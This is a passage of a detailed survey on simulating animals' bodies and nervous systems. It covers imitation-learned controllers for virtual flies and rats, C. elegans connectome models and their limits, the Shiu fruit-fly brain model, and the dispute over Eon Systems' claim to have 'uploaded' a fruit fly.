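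Σ ‖pₘ(q) − vₘ‖²

where vₘ is the observed position of point m, pₘ(q) is its position on the simulated body, and the sum runs over all the points. The film shows the surface of the body, not the joints underneath, so the software also estimates a fixed offset for each point. The result, after some interpolation, is a target posture for every 2 milliseconds.

The joint angles are therefore estimates, and some are more accurate than others. Vaxenburg and colleagues had only overhead video of the walking flies in their own dataset. They estimated the height of each step from a separate side-view film, and added a term to the formula to pull uncertain joints towards the fly's resting posture.

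The controller is a network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the next five target postures, expressed as differences from the body's current posture, and compresses them into 60 numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call a "motor intention". The decoder receives these numbers along with signals from the body, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity. It sends commands to 61 actuators, which apply turning forces to the joints.

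After each step, the program scores the result. With the settings for the fly, the main terms of the reward are

r = r(position) + r(orientation) + r(joints) + r(feet) − 0.02‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a′‖² − 0.001E

The first four terms reward imitation. The others penalise strong commands, abrupt changes in the commands, and effort: a is the current set of commands, a′ is the previous set, and E is a capped estimate of the mechanical power used. Each imitation term has the form

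r(i) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the simulated fly and the recorded one on that measure, and σᵢ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. For joints, dᵢ combines the errors in all the joint angles. A perfect match scores 1, an error equal to σᵢ scores 0.61, and an error three times as large scores 0.01. No term specifies a gait, so the network learns to coordinate the legs by copying flies that already do.

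Training runs 4,096 simulated flies in parallel. Each starts at a random moment in the recordings, in the posture the real fly had at that moment. The program restarts any fly that strays too far from its target. A second network predicts the reward to expect in each situation, and the training algorithm reinforces commands that do better than predicted. Each time step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%, so a reward 27 milliseconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Since a fly's walking step takes roughly 130 milliseconds, the training mostly favours commands that bring reward within a fraction of a walking step.

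The fly reached 95% of its best score on unseen recordings after about 120 million steps, which is nearly three days of simulated walking. In a comparison on the same fly movements, MIMIC-MJX took 40 minutes to train, and the earlier software from Vaxenburg and colleagues took about five hours.

#### How well the copies hold up

Vaxenburg and colleagues compared their own walking controller with real flies in more detail. Their simulated fly, flybody, kept an average of 3.9 feet on the ground at 1 centimetre a second and 3.1 at 4 centimetres a second, closely matching real flies. The order and timing of its steps also matched well. Like real flies, it turned by shortening its steps on the inside of the turn and lengthening them on the outside. Unlike real flies, it adjusted its front legs more in left turns than in right turns.

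The simulated rat was a harder test for Zhang and colleagues because it also had to rear and groom. Its body points were typically about 7 millimetres from their targets, which is less than 5% of a rat's length. The team trained it on five-second clips and then had it follow three-hour recordings. About 83% of the runs lasted at least two minutes without a reset. Most of the improvement on unseen clips came from the first 50 training clips, or about four minutes of film.

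A simulated animal can closely match the real one's movement using different commands, because many combinations of forces can produce the same movement. Zhang and colleagues say that the forces their controllers produce may not be the ones the animal uses. Recordings of muscle activity would narrow the possibilities.

These controllers also need to be given target postures, so they can make an animal walk but can't determine where it goes. Zhang and colleagues solve this by freezing the decoder and training a new network to send it motor intentions. They tested this on a simulated rat that had to climb out of a bumpy bowl. The rat escaped with the frozen decoder but not with a network trained from scratch. When they gave the joints an easier type of actuator, the rat with the network trained from scratch also escaped, but only 0.7% of its postures fell within the range of real rats' postures,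 compared with 97.4% with the frozen decoder.

The frozen decoder also limited the rat to about 0.6 metres a second on flat ground, because the recordings contained little faster movement. The network trained from scratch reached 2 metres a second, but with a jittery, unnatural gait.

### Flight and obstacle avoidance

Real flies steer in the air mostly by making small changes to a standard wing beat. The flight controller of Vaxenburg and colleagues similarly plays back the wing beat of a hovering fly while a trained network adds corrections. The playback alone can't keep the simulated fly hovering steadily.

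The team trained the network on 43 seconds of flight, including mirror-image copies of the recordings. The recorded flies belonged to a larger species than the modelled one, because no better data on free flight were available. On 56 flights kept out of training, the simulated fly's median distance from the real fly's path was 0.25 millimetres.

The reward covered the body's path and orientation but not the wing movements. The simulated fly still turned as real flies do, with slight differences between its left and right wing strokes. This is better evidence of realism than the small error in its path, although the built-in wing beat helped the network. Real flies varied their wing-beat frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, but the simulated fly varied its own by no more than about 10, roughly the limit set by its design.

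Avoiding obstacles in flight requires vision. *Integrating Brain and Biomechanical Models* (2018) described an earlier fly model that flew by sight, with a hand-written algorithm as its "brain". Vaxenburg and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They kept the flight network fixed and trained another network to steer it, using two simulated eyes of 32 by 32 pixels each, about as coarse as a fly's. The steering network was rewarded for holding a set speed and height, and a run ended if the fly touched the ground or a wall. The trained fly kept its height over bumpy ground with a median error of 0.45 millimetres, and reliably flew the length of a winding trench without hitting the walls. The team did not report how well real flies fly through such a trench.

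Wang-Chen and colleagues had NeuroMechFly walk over rough terrain to an odour source with an obstacle in the way. One network located the obstacle, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, used the obstacle's position and the odour signals to set how sharply the fly turned. The fly reached the odour source in eight of the nine runs shown in the paper.

### Odour plumes, homing and pursuit

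A fly can find the source of an odour by comparing its strength on the left and right sides of the head if the odour gets steadily stronger towards the source. But moving air breaks an odour into patches, so a fly close to the source may smell nothing for a while. Here Wang-Chen and colleagues used a rule that other researchers had derived from walking flies. The simulated fly switches at random between walking, stopping and turning. The more often it has met the odour recently, the more likely it is to turn upwind.

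The simulated fly came within 15 millimetres of the source in only 9 of 100 runs. Real flies had a similarly low success rate, although they had a larger arena and more time. A controller that always found the source would therefore be a less accurate model of a fly.

An animal has to keep track of where it has been to find its way home without landmarks. NeuroMechFly does this by measuring its steps. The total length of the steps on both sides indicates how far it has walked, and the difference between the sides indicates how much it has turned. These estimates accounted for 98% of the variation in forward movement and 96% of the variation in turning. But a single badly misjudged turn can make every later position estimate wrong, and Wang-Chen and colleagues suggest that a fly may need landmarks to correct such errors. They did not make the simulated fly walk home, though this would take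 little extra work because the way home is the reverse of the total displacement. The desert robot described earlier used landmarks to return to its starting place.

In a pursuit task, one simulated fly followed another, much as a male follows a female during courtship. The follower's eyes supplied input to a connectome-based model of the fly's visual system, and an engineered controller steered it. The follower succeeded in every run on flat ground. On blocks, it usually succeeded if its head moved to cancel its body's swaying, and usually failed if its head stayed rigid.

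Catching prey would also require the fly to intercept its target and seize it. Interception is a familiar engineering problem, and guided missiles often solve it by turning at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. None of the simulated animals in this section catches prey, but it is reasonable to expect that one could.

### Learning about places

Most of these controllers stop learning when their training ends. A real fly that steps on a hot patch may avoid it afterwards, but a simulated fly with a fixed network will respond the same way the next time, unless the designer has given it memory.

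*A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* (2023) describes a virtual rat that learns about places. The model is based on place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and on replay, in which these cells fire again in sequences that trace routes. The experiments used mazes in which the goal stayed put or moved, a detour became necessary, or a shortcut opened. A similar model could presumably learn to avoid a place if a penalty replaced the reward, but these experiments were about reaching goals.

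### Comparing the inside of the controller with a brain

The comparisons so far are between movements. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues also compared activity inside the controller with activity in real brains. They recorded from neurons in the striatum and motor cortex, two brain areas involved in movement, while rats behaved freely. They then trained a network to make a simulated rat body imitate the rats' movements.

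Activity in the network predicted the structure of the rats' neural activity better than any measurement of the rats' movements. The team concluded that both brain areas may work out the commands needed for a desired movement, as they had trained the network to do. In 2025 they discovered that a software bug had excluded many neurons from the analysis. *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixing the bug increased the number of striatal neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 and left the conclusions unchanged.

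This is some evidence of a mechanistic match, but only at a coarse level. In Marr's terms, the network and the brain areas may compute the same thing, but the network's units don't correspond to particular neurons in the rat, and its wiring did not come from a rat's brain.

A simulated zebrafish larva called simZFish follows the animal's biology more closely. When a current carries a larva downstream, the riverbed seems to slide past below it, and the larva swims to cancel the motion, a behaviour called the optomotor response. *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and Zunino, 2025) reports a simulation of this response with a realistic body. According to Robohub, the team copied the arrangement of known neural circuits into the simulation, and then into a robot that swam upstream on its own using vision.

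Auke Ijspeert, whose laboratory at EPFL took part, told Wevolver that simulation can test whether a mechanism is sufficient. Animal experiments can show that a mechanism is necessary, but not that it is sufficient, because researchers cannot remove all the others. In the simulation, the fish held its position using vision alone. Ijspeert says only that vision is sufficient "in principle", and the result does not show that real larvae rely on it alone.

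Another virtual zebrafish swims against a current without prior training on any recordings or tasks. Leo Kozachkov, who worked on it, told Schrafft in *Embodied AI* that, to the team's knowledge, it was the first such model whose brain-like behaviour came entirely from pursuing its own goal.

### What is still missing

The table uses the faithfulness scale from the previous section, where grade 1 means a match in situations that the builders recorded or trained on.

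| Behaviour | Engineered method | Comparison with the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by heat, sound or smell | Compare left and right | Grade 1 for the two-sensor heat vehicle; NeuroMechFly not compared |
| Walking | Oscillators with reflexes, or imitation learning | Grade 1 |
| Flight | Stored wing beat plus a trained network | Grade 1, with too little change in wing-beat frequency |
| Avoiding obstacles | Vision and reinforcement learning | Task completed, no comparison |
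| Tracking an odour plume | Random switching, biased by recent odour | Similar success rate under different conditions |
| Homing | Adding up steps, or matching landmarks | Simulated fly estimates its position only; a robot returned by landmarks |
| Pursuit and prey capture | Visual tracking | Follows another fly, catches nothing |
| Learning about places | Model of place cells | Seeks goals in mazes; avoidance not tested |
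| Taking off, landing, feeding, mating, laying eggs | None in the systems described here | None |

None of these systems combines all the listed behaviours. Flybody comes closest to combining walking and flight, but it uses a separate controller for each. The team trained the flight controller with the legs frozen and the walking controller with the wings disabled, so neither controller can make the fly take off or land. NeuroMechFly combines vision, smell, walking over rough ground and head movements in a single task. It can't fly or feed yet, though its builders say the framework could support both.

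The virtual rats cover a wider range of behaviour with a single network. The one trained with MIMIC-MJX walks, rears and grooms, but the recording determines when it does each. An earlier one, from DeepMind and Harvard, used one network for four tasks: jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze, escaping from hilly ground and tapping a ball twice with precise timing. The experimenters chose which task it did, whereas a real rat has to decide for itself, throughout its life, whether to eat, hide or sleep.

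Switching between behaviours depends on internal states such as hunger, fatigue and arousal. A crude version of this switching is easy to build. Grey Walter's robot tortoises changed how they responded to light as their battery voltage fell. But in animals, internal states also change how neurons respond throughout the brain, through chemicals called neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely leave these chemicals out.

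Researchers have hardly attempted to simulate mating, since following another fly is only the start of courtship. Recovery from injury is also missing. Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated rat still followed its targets well when they changed the mass of its head, but a heavy head is a much milder problem than a lost leg. An engineer could remove a simulated leg and retrain the controller, whereas an injured animal has to cope with its damaged body.

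The body models also limit what the controllers can do. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that most are made of rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. In MIMIC-MJX, the legs of the simulated fly and rat can make contact with the floor but not with the rest of the body, so the rat can make grooming movements without touching its own body.

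## The nematode worm: what its wiring diagram does and does not give

If a wiring diagram were enough to simulate an animal, someone would probably have simulated *C. elegans* long ago. John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. Each of the 302 neurons has a name, and biologists can find the same ones in every worm. The worms are transparent and cheap to keep, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that consumer hardware can run a simulation of the whole nervous system.

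Yet no simulation reproduces everything a worm does. Worms crawl, reverse, turn and sleep. When their food runs out, they search nearby first and then farther away. They follow gradients of salt and temperature, and they learn to avoid chemicals and temperatures they have encountered alongside harm. Neither the wiring nor computing power is the main obstacle, so the worm is a good animal for finding out what else a simulation needs.

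The 1986 map, which White's team pieced together from several animals, is incomplete. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are contacts where electric current passes directly from one neuron to another. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), it left a major gap in the connections of the nerve cord along the belly. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms. Even between worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, and nobody knows yet how much this matters for a simulation.

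### Early attempts and a failed forecast

The first models covered only crawling. In the late 1990s two teams, one at the University of Oregon and one in Japan, planned to simulate the whole worm, but neither finished. Around 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement and got the simulated worm to back away from a poke on the head. The group didn't know how strong the real worm's connections were, so they used machine learning to search for strengths that made the simulated worm respond correctly. Kaufman's survey *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011) calls this step "kind of cheating". Because the strengths were chosen to produce the response, the simulation can't show that the real wiring produces it.

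OpenWorm, a volunteer project that publishes all its software, started in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe its aim in *OpenWorm* as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project uses one model, c302, for the neurons and another, Sibernetic, for the soft body in fluid. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals run only from the neurons to the body. In 2015 the project's coordinator, Stephen Larson, told CNN that it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal.

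David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought the project had the wrong data. He compared the connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left. His own project, Nemaload, was meant to use light to disturb single neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded.

In a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. He put the chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. He split the remaining 0.2% between the task being hard enough to take eight years (0.16%) and some event disrupting neuroscience (0.04%). He agreed that he was probably underestimating the time, as planners usually do, but said that knowing about the error did not correct it.

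Both forecasts failed. According to a 2021 follow-up on the same forum, Dalrymple left the project in 2012 and later said that $1 million in early funding would have saved it from cancellation then. The tools were also immature. Researchers did not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and it was hard to track individual neurons in an animal that constantly bends.

People disagreed at the time about whether to simulate the worm before better measurements existed. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth reported that David Hall, who had helped collect the connectome data, advised against spending time on a simulation because biologists did not know whether many of the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Larson replied that building a simulation shows which measurements are missing, and that modellers can fill in the values later. Hall was right about the results, but a later, better model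 reused OpenWorm's neuron shapes and three-dimensional body.

### What the wiring leaves out

Besides the strength of each synapse, a wiring diagram leaves out its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. Knowing which chemicals a neuron releases doesn't always reveal the sign. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of the neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate but also releases peptides, and excites AIY overall.

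The diagram also doesn't show how a neuron responds to its input. Most worm neurons send graded (smoothly varying) signals, though a few fire all-or-nothing pulses, so a unit that fires at a threshold would be a poor model of most of them. To measure a neuron's electrical properties accurately, an experimenter has to cut open an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to the cell. This can be done for at most about three neurons at a time, according to a 2025 Asterisk article on the history of worm simulation. Modellers therefore have direct measurements for only a few cells and guess the rest from similar ones.

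Neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry such signals, and around 150 candidate receptors for them. Biologists have identified 461 pairs in which a receptor responds to a particular peptide. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

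Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, so a worm may use different parts of the same wiring when it is roaming quickly than when it is feeding in one place. A fixed diagram doesn't show which connections are active in each state.

Learning also changes the connections, so a simulation with fixed connection strengths can't pass Kaufman's test, which requires copying what a particular worm has learned. Modellers can partly solve this by adding the effect of learning by hand, so that the simulated worm behaves as if it remembers. For example, real worms seek the salt concentration at which they previously found food. Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, reproduced this behaviour using experimental data on how much glutamate one salt-sensing neuron releases after different experiences.

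### Activating neurons one at a time

Twelve years after Dalrymple described his plan, Randi and colleagues at Princeton made many of the measurements he had wanted. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They immobilised each worm but kept it awake. Every 30 seconds they aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse at a single neuron, while a microscope recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head. They repeated this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms.

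The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, or about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these pairs (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response. About 11% of those responses were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition shows only in a neuron that is already active. For many other pairs, the data did not settle whether there was a connection.

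Neurons were more likely to respond to each other if a synapse or gap junction directly connected them. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs consistently showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that they are only weakly connected to in the connectome.

A signal can also reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so comparing the atlas with single synapses would understate what the wiring diagram can predict. The team therefore built a standard simulation from the connectome, activated its neurons in the same way and compared the responses with the atlas. The R² was below 0, which means the simulation predicted the responses less accurately than guessing the average every time.

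The team then fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. This is a more serious problem for connectome models than the first result, because it suggests that the diagram would not be enough even if modellers knew every strength and sign. However, the simulation's simplifying assumptions about timing and about how neurons respond may account for part of the failure.

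To test whether signals outside synapses were responsible, the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release peptides and some other neuromodulators. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better, though still poorly. The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. Its few outgoing connections are all weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID releases. The team found 53 more pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, some of them within a second.

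The atlas also has limits. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their nervous systems may not be entirely normal. Responses varied from trial to trial, sometimes in sign. The atlas shows the total effect of one neuron on another by every route, so it doesn't isolate individual connections. Still, when no neurons were being stimulated, the measured responses predicted which ones tend to be active together better than the connectome did, whether the connectome was used directly or in a simulation.

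### The integrative model of 2024

The most complete published simulation of the worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. Unlike OpenWorm, it has a closed loop. The simulated worm's sensory input is the concentration of food around it.

The neurons are far more detailed than the threshold units common in fly models. Each has a realistic branching shape, which the program divides into pieces less than 2 micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest according to their function. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and a simplified calculation of thrust and drag lets the body simulation run at 30 frames a second.

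Sources differ on how much of the nervous system the model covers. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as simulating all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the complete network as future work.

The simulated worm zigzags towards food, and Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out that real worms have been seen to approach attractive places in the same way. The modelling team also compared the simulated neurons' activity with recordings from worms, using a table of how closely each pair of neurons rises and falls together on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical entry was off by about 0.28. However, the team had adjusted the connections to reproduce recorded activity, without strictly requiring each one to have the sign suggested by the neuron's transmitter. The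 agreement therefore shows that a detailed network with roughly the right wiring can be fitted to the data, but not that the fitted connections are the worm's own.

Removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from BAAIWorm disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement. This is a weaker test than comparing the model with a rewired version, because almost any network would work badly without its connections. On the scale used earlier, BAAIWorm reaches grade 1 for one behaviour, zigzagging towards food. It has not been shown to do the other things worms do, including moving away from harm.

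### Where things stand in 2026

Since then, most models have improved on one part of the problem. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) covers about 15 neurons that control forward and backward crawling, driven by signals from more than 100 others. It reproduces worms' seemingly random switching between the two directions. Some models leave out the neurons. OIST's *A leap in behavioral modelling* describes one that generates sequences of body shapes and calculates how they would push the worm along. The simulated worm's speed and rate of switching between behaviours closely match those of real worms, so the model simulates behaviour well, but it does not emulate the nervous system.

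Another approach is to train artificial neural networks on recordings of worm neurons to predict what the neurons will do next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such project, which used recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate.

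It is also unclear how much the exact wiring contributes. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used worm connectomes as untrained reservoirs and tested them on computing tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better. This is a warning against assuming that real wiring will improve a model, but the tasks were not worm behaviours, and there is no reason to expect a worm's wiring to be good at anything else.

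Modellers have begun to describe the missing signals. Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, proposes treating the worm's nervous system as five layers that combine differently over time: gap junctions, synapses, monoamines (a group of neuromodulators that includes dopamine), neuropeptides and hormones. In this analysis, a few feedback loops dominate each network, including circuits that biologists already knew. Nobody has yet used this method of analysis to run a worm in a simulated body.

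### The avoidance reflex

A worm that meets something harmful at its front end stops, backs away and often turns before it moves off again. Biologists know the circuit behind this response well, and test it by stroking the worm with an eyebrow hair glued to a probe, prodding it with a metal pick, or tapping the dish. The table lists the main neurons, and most entries stand for a pair or a larger group. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* identifies the sensory neurons.

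| Job | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Detect gentle touch near the front | ALM, AVM |
| Detect gentle touch near the back | PLM, PVM |
| Detect harsh touch | PVD, FLP and others |
| Detect noxious chemicals | ASH, ADF, ASK |
| Command backward movement | AVA, AVD, AVE |
| Command forward movement | AVB, PVC |
| Drive the muscles backward | DA, VA |
| Drive the muscles forward | DB, VB |

OpenWorm's design document *DD019* (2026) describes how touch leads to movement. Pressing the skin in by 1 or 2 micrometres opens channels in the touch neurons, and the resulting current fades within a fraction of a second even if the pressure continues. When the front of the worm is touched, ALM and AVM excite AVD, which excites AVA. AVA then drives the motor neurons that send waves of bending from tail to head, and the worm backs away. When the back is touched, PLM excites PVC and inhibits AVD, so the worm speeds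 up forwards. Real worms start to reverse 300 to 800 milliseconds after a tap.

#### A model that matched the surgery

Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, built the most thoroughly tested simulation of this reflex. Their model, modWorm, simulates 279 of the worm's neurons with graded signals and represents the body as a flexible rod. In the basic version, they based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses instead of fitting it individually. They assumed that glutamate and acetylcholine always excite and GABA always inhibits.

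They simulated touch by feeding current into the neurons that detect it. For both gentle and harsh touch, the worm backed away when touched at the front and moved forward when touched at the back. In another run, the worm crawled forward for six seconds before they stimulated ALM and AVM for two. The worm stopped and reversed, and the wave of activity in its motor neurons also changed direction. Stimulating the pair of RIV neurons made the worm turn by about 90°, unless they had first removed the SMDV neurons.

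Biologists had killed particular neurons in real worms and recorded how each loss changed the response to touch. Kim and colleagues removed the same neurons from the model, and its responses matched the experiments in 19 of 20 cases. Killing the PVC neurons in real worms reverses the response to harsh touch at the rear, but removing them from the model did not. Removing random pairs of neurons made little difference on average, so the response depended on particular cells.

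The model also made a prediction that contradicted AVA's textbook role as a command neuron for moving backward. Without AVA, the simulated worm could barely move forward after a gentle touch on the tail, and in about half the runs it went backward. The team then used light to kill AVA in living worms. After a touch, these worms moved forward at an average of 19 micrometres a second, compared with 13 in the model without AVA and 142 in the intact model. Of the 26 worms tested, 16 moved backward for at least a second.

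This is grade 3 evidence, and the AVA result is especially strong because the team made the prediction before the experiment. The 20 comparisons were less strict, since they tested only the direction and rough speed of movement. The team also chose the currents that carried the simulated worm farthest, and applied the stimulus directly to the neurons, without simulating skin or touch channels. Still, a model with simple rules for its connections got most of a protective reflex right, even though the atlas shows that such rules predict activity across the whole head poorly. Perhaps the reflex is easier to predict because it runs through short, strong connections to a few command neurons. Not all of its signals travel through wired connections, however. Randi and colleagues found that activating the right AVD neuron excites the left one, almost certainly through peptides, since most maps show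 no connection between them.

#### What other models have done

Other simulations of the circuit are less complete. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* describes a model with 302 detailed neurons and 6,702 synapses but no body. Its builders stimulate the touch neurons, observe which motor neurons become active, and infer the behaviour from that. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* mentions an artificial neural network, built by other researchers, that models the worm's response to aversive stimuli more broadly.

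OpenWorm also has a tap-withdrawal circuit, but according to a note in its code, the circuit "does not produce the correct behavior". As of February 2026, the program fed artificial currents to the sensory neurons and a ready-made rhythm to the motor neurons. The design document proposes replacing both, so that a tap deforms the simulated skin and the neurons' activity produces the reversal. The proposed design also includes a direct excitatory connection from PVD to AVA, which would send the worm backward, whereas Kim and colleagues got forward movement by stimulating PVD together with another neuron, PDE.

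To pass OpenWorm's test, the worm must start to reverse within a second of the tap, back up by at least one body length, and crawl forward again within ten seconds. It must also tell a touch on the head from a touch on the tail. It doesn't have to learn anything from the tap or avoid the place where it happened.

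## The fruit fly: running a whole nervous system in a simulated body

BAAIWorm gives the worm's neurons realistic shapes and many kinds of ion channel. Most fruit fly modellers instead treat every neuron as the same simple unit, but they simulate the whole brain and have recently added the nerve cord.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

This is the threshold unit described earlier, called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Two equations describe how its voltage changes between spikes:

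τₘ dv/dt = V₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input currently arriving through the synapses. The first equation pulls v towards V₀ + g, at a speed set by τₘ, which is 20 milliseconds. The second makes g fade, with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, v returns to −52, and the neuron ignores its input for the next 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the neuron's targets, where it changes each target's g by

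Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses in the connection, and s is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The wiring diagram enters the model only through n and s. A single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at most, because g fades before v can catch up with it. It takes roughly 160 synapses acting together to make the neuron fire.

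### A brain model with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used these equations to simulate 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a fly's brain. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if software predicted that more than half of its output sites release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

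They took every setting from earlier recordings and models except the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which they chose so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second brought a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart, so its firing indicates that the fly is about to feed. Raising or lowering the value by 30% made the model only slightly less accurate.

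Neurons in the model stay silent until the experimenter activates some of them. In the largest test, the team activated 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, and checked whether MN9 fired. They then used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, though predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87%. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding this screen, in which most types had no effect on the proboscis, the figure was 84%.

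The predictions depended on the real wiring. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation of the real network, but in only 1 of 100 simulations when the team shuffled the connection weights at random.

Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had used the feeding circuit to set the model's adjustable number. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from real flies matched the prediction. Someone looking only at the direct connections might expect both groups to activate it, but in the model, three inhibitory neurons hold back the second group.

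Some of the errors have clear causes. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but in the model it inhibits neurons that are already silent, so it has no effect. The model also got a type called Usnea wrong, probably because Usnea neurons signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When the team blocked neuropeptide processing in these neurons, real flies behaved as if the neurons had been silenced.

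### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, which gave the brain model a body in March 2026. In Eon Systems' video, a fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana. It stops when virtual dust collects on its antennae, grooms itself, walks on and eats. The company combined parts that mostly existed already:

| Part | Origin | Job |
|---|---|---|
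| Brain | The model by Shiu and colleagues | Turns activity in sensory neurons into activity in neurons that command movement |
| Visual system | A published model of 64 types of visual neuron | Passes visual activity to the brain |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints | Moves and makes contact with the world |
| Movement controllers | NeuroMechFly's, slightly modified | Coordinate the legs and carry out each behaviour |
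| Interface | Eon | Connects events in the world to the brain, and the brain to the controllers |

The brain controls the body through descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than a thousand of them, and Eon used a handful. oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and aDN1 starts grooming. MN9, a motor neuron, starts feeding. Eon compares them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict what the car will do without simulating the engine.

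The comparison also shows how much the simulation depends on parts other than the brain model. The brain model has no nerve cord, so separate controllers, already trained to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. Eon says its team chose some of the mappings between neurons and movements by hand, and somewhat arbitrarily. It calls the visual activity "decorative" because that activity has little influence on what the fly does. It also says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

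With these controllers, a short script could produce a similar video by making the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar, and otherwise walk towards the taste. Eon didn't report a control with a rewired connectome, so the demonstration doesn't show that the connectome contributes more than such a script would.

### The dispute over "upload"

Eon's public claims were much bolder than its technical account. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced the work under the title *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). That figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, 91% of whose predictions agreed with experiments. If so, it describes a brain without a body and doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Nearly two-thirds of those predictions concern whether one type of neuron activates MN9.

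Some of the strongest objections came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* warns that viral posts can bypass scientific scrutiny, and calls for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex also reports that Andregg said the motor neurons were missing because nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon couldn't trace them.

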